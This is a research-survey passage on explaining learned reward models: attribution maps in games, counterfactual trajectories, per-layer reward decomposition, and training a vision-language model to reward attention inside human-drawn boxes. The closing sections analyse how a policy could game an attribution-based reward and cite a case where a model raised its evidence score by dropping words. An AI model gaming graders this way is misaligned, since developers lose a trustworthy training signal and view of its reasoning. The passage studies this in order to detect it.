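Attribution has been used on graders for less time than on policies. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied it to networks that had learned to predict rewards in simple games. In one game, an agent had to reach a goal square. The attribution map suggested that the network relied almost entirely on the picture after the move, although the true reward also depended on where the goal had been before the move. The researchers guessed that the network gave a reward whenever the goal was not visible, since the agent covers the goal when it reaches it.

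They confirmed this with pictures that could not occur in the game. When they removed the goal, the network predicted a reward of nearly 1. When they added a second goal and let the agent reach one, the network predicted about 0.

The map for the submarine game Seaquest was brightest on the score display. The network had a dataset shortcut, because a change in the displayed score was almost enough to predict the reward. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to help, and the network relied mostly on the ball. Michaud and colleagues then removed the display from both games. As expected from the maps, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

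However, the maps did not predict what a policy would learn from the reward. An agent trained on the noisy Seaquest reward without the display scored 540, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display, the scores were 712 and 1,746. Removing the display, the learned reward's main cue, had not made that reward any worse relative to the true one. Michaud and colleagues explain that a large change to a reward, such as doubling every value, may not matter, while a small change that swaps the two best outcomes can alter the whole policy. An engineer who finds a cue in a map of a grader therefore still has to find out whether a policy would exploit it.

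Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed poorly in these games, which is a reason to be cautious about using integrated gradients to explain a robot grader such as Robometer.

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) explained rewards through behaviour instead of pixels. Their method takes part of an agent's path, generates an alternative from the same starting point, and shows the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a person might infer that the grader penalises swerving.

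To test the explanations, Wehner and colleagues trained a small network on 800 such pairs and used it to predict the rewards of new paths. Its predictions correlated with the real rewards at 0.60 at most, so the pairs contained useful but incomplete information. The experiment covered one reward function in one simple game, and no people took part. The approach might still suit robot graders, because a pair of videos showing the right and the wrong drawer would clearly show that the grader scores them alike.

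### Splitting a reward among layers

In April 2026, a software library made it easier to look inside the reward models that grade chat responses. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, uses the fact that each layer of a transformer adds two vectors to a running total, one from attention and one from a small network called an MLP. The reward model multiplies the final total by a fixed vector of weights, w, to get the score. If h₀ is the starting vector, aₗ and mₗ are the vectors that layer l adds, and b is a constant, the reward is

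r = w·h₀ + Σₗ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b

Each term in the sum is one component's contribution. The split is exact, apart from a final rescaling step that Nadaf treats as part of w.

Nadaf applied this to two text-only models with 32 layers each, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, and compared each component's contribution with its causal effect. He measured the causal effect by taking a good and a bad response to the same prompt, replacing the component's activity on the good response with its activity on the bad one, and recording how much the reward changed.

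The size of a component's contribution and the size of its causal effect did not agree. Across the 64 components, their average rank correlation was −0.256 in Skywork-Reward and −0.027 in ArmoRM. For a pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, the three largest contributions in Skywork-Reward came from the MLPs in the last three layers, while the three largest causal effects came from the first two layers.

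For example, suppose layer 1 detects that a response is polite but represents this in a form that doesn't affect the score directly. Layer 2 then uses this to add 4 points. The formula assigns 0 points to layer 1 and 4 to layer 2, but disabling either layer would remove all 4 points. Later layers can also perform the same computation, in which case disabling one has little effect even if it appears to contribute a lot.

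The exact correlations deserve little weight because they come from three pairs of responses per model, although other parts of the study used about 695. The causal test may also exaggerate the importance of the early layers. Their activity mostly reflects individual words, so swapping it between two different responses could garble the text and change the reward for reasons unrelated to quality. But the simple case shows that a disagreement is possible even with perfect measurements. Nadaf recommends using contributions to explore and causal tests to support causal claims.

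The result also doesn't apply directly to relevance maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients trace influence through all the layers back to the input, so they can attribute part of the score to polite wording even though layer 1 adds nothing to the score by itself. An engineer looking for a cue usually needs this kind of attribution, because knowing that the last MLP contributed 5.6 points doesn't show whether the score depended on the image, the answer's length or a polite phrase. Neither of the two models can take images, so the experiment doesn't show how graders of vision-language policies would behave.

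### When the map becomes part of the reward

If relevance maps can show that a model is using the wrong part of an image, developers might reward it for using the right part. Gong and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL. They used 8,080 questions with a human-drawn box around the region needed for the answer, and added an alignment score to the usual rewards for correctness and format:

alignment = relevance inside the box / relevance in the whole image

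The attribution map traces relevance from the image to the model's written reasoning and from there to the answer. It takes almost no extra computation, which matters because training requires a map for every sampled response.

The 7-billion-parameter model improved on most benchmarks. For example, its accuracy on questions about charts rose from 84.0% to 88.2%. The same training without the alignment score reached 87.9%, so much of this gain came from ordinary training. Across nine benchmarks, the alignment score added an average of 1.5 points, and more than half of that came from SalBench, a test of finding the odd one out in a picture. A version trained on the alignment score alone, with no reward for correct answers, scored only 0.6 points lower than the full method. The score therefore seems to be a useful training signal, at least for the amount of training in this study.

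The maps may not remain trustworthy after such training, because they have become part of the grader and a policy could learn to improve them without relying more on the right region. Suppose a response has 20 units of relevance inside the box and 80 outside, for an alignment of 0.20. If the model triples its use of the boxed region, the relevance inside rises to 60 and the alignment rises to 0.43. The alignment would also rise to 0.43 if the relevance inside stayed at 20 and the relevance outside fell to 27, but the model would then be using the image less than before and perhaps guessing more from the question.

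The map also counts only direct contributions from each piece of the image. The vision encoder has already mixed information from across the image, so a cue in the background could reach the answer through a piece inside the box. Gong and colleagues accept that their maps may be less faithful than slower methods and argue that indirect contributions are minor. That may be true of a model before training, but rewarding low direct relevance on the background could lead the model to use the background indirectly instead.

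These are arguments about what could happen, and *Saliency-R1* doesn't report such behaviour. Something similar did happen in *Evidence-RL*, where a model raised its average evidence score by leaving out words that didn't depend on the image.

Some of the reported improvements would appear whether or not the policy was gaming the map. The share of relevance inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, but training rewarded this share. Twelve volunteers also rated the new maps higher, at 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.6, but a gamed map would look better to them too.

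A test that changes the image is more informative. When Gong and colleagues added noise to the important region, the trained model lost more accuracy than the original one, which suggests that training had made it rely more on that region. Developers who reward a policy based on its attribution map could repeat this test throughout training and keep the results out of the reward. If the alignment score kept rising while the effect of the noise stopped growing, the policy would probably be learning to raise the score without relying more on the region.

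Even a real improvement in alignment would not remove every shortcut. A hospital's marker that overlaps the lung in an X-ray lies inside the box, so the reward would encourage the model to use it.
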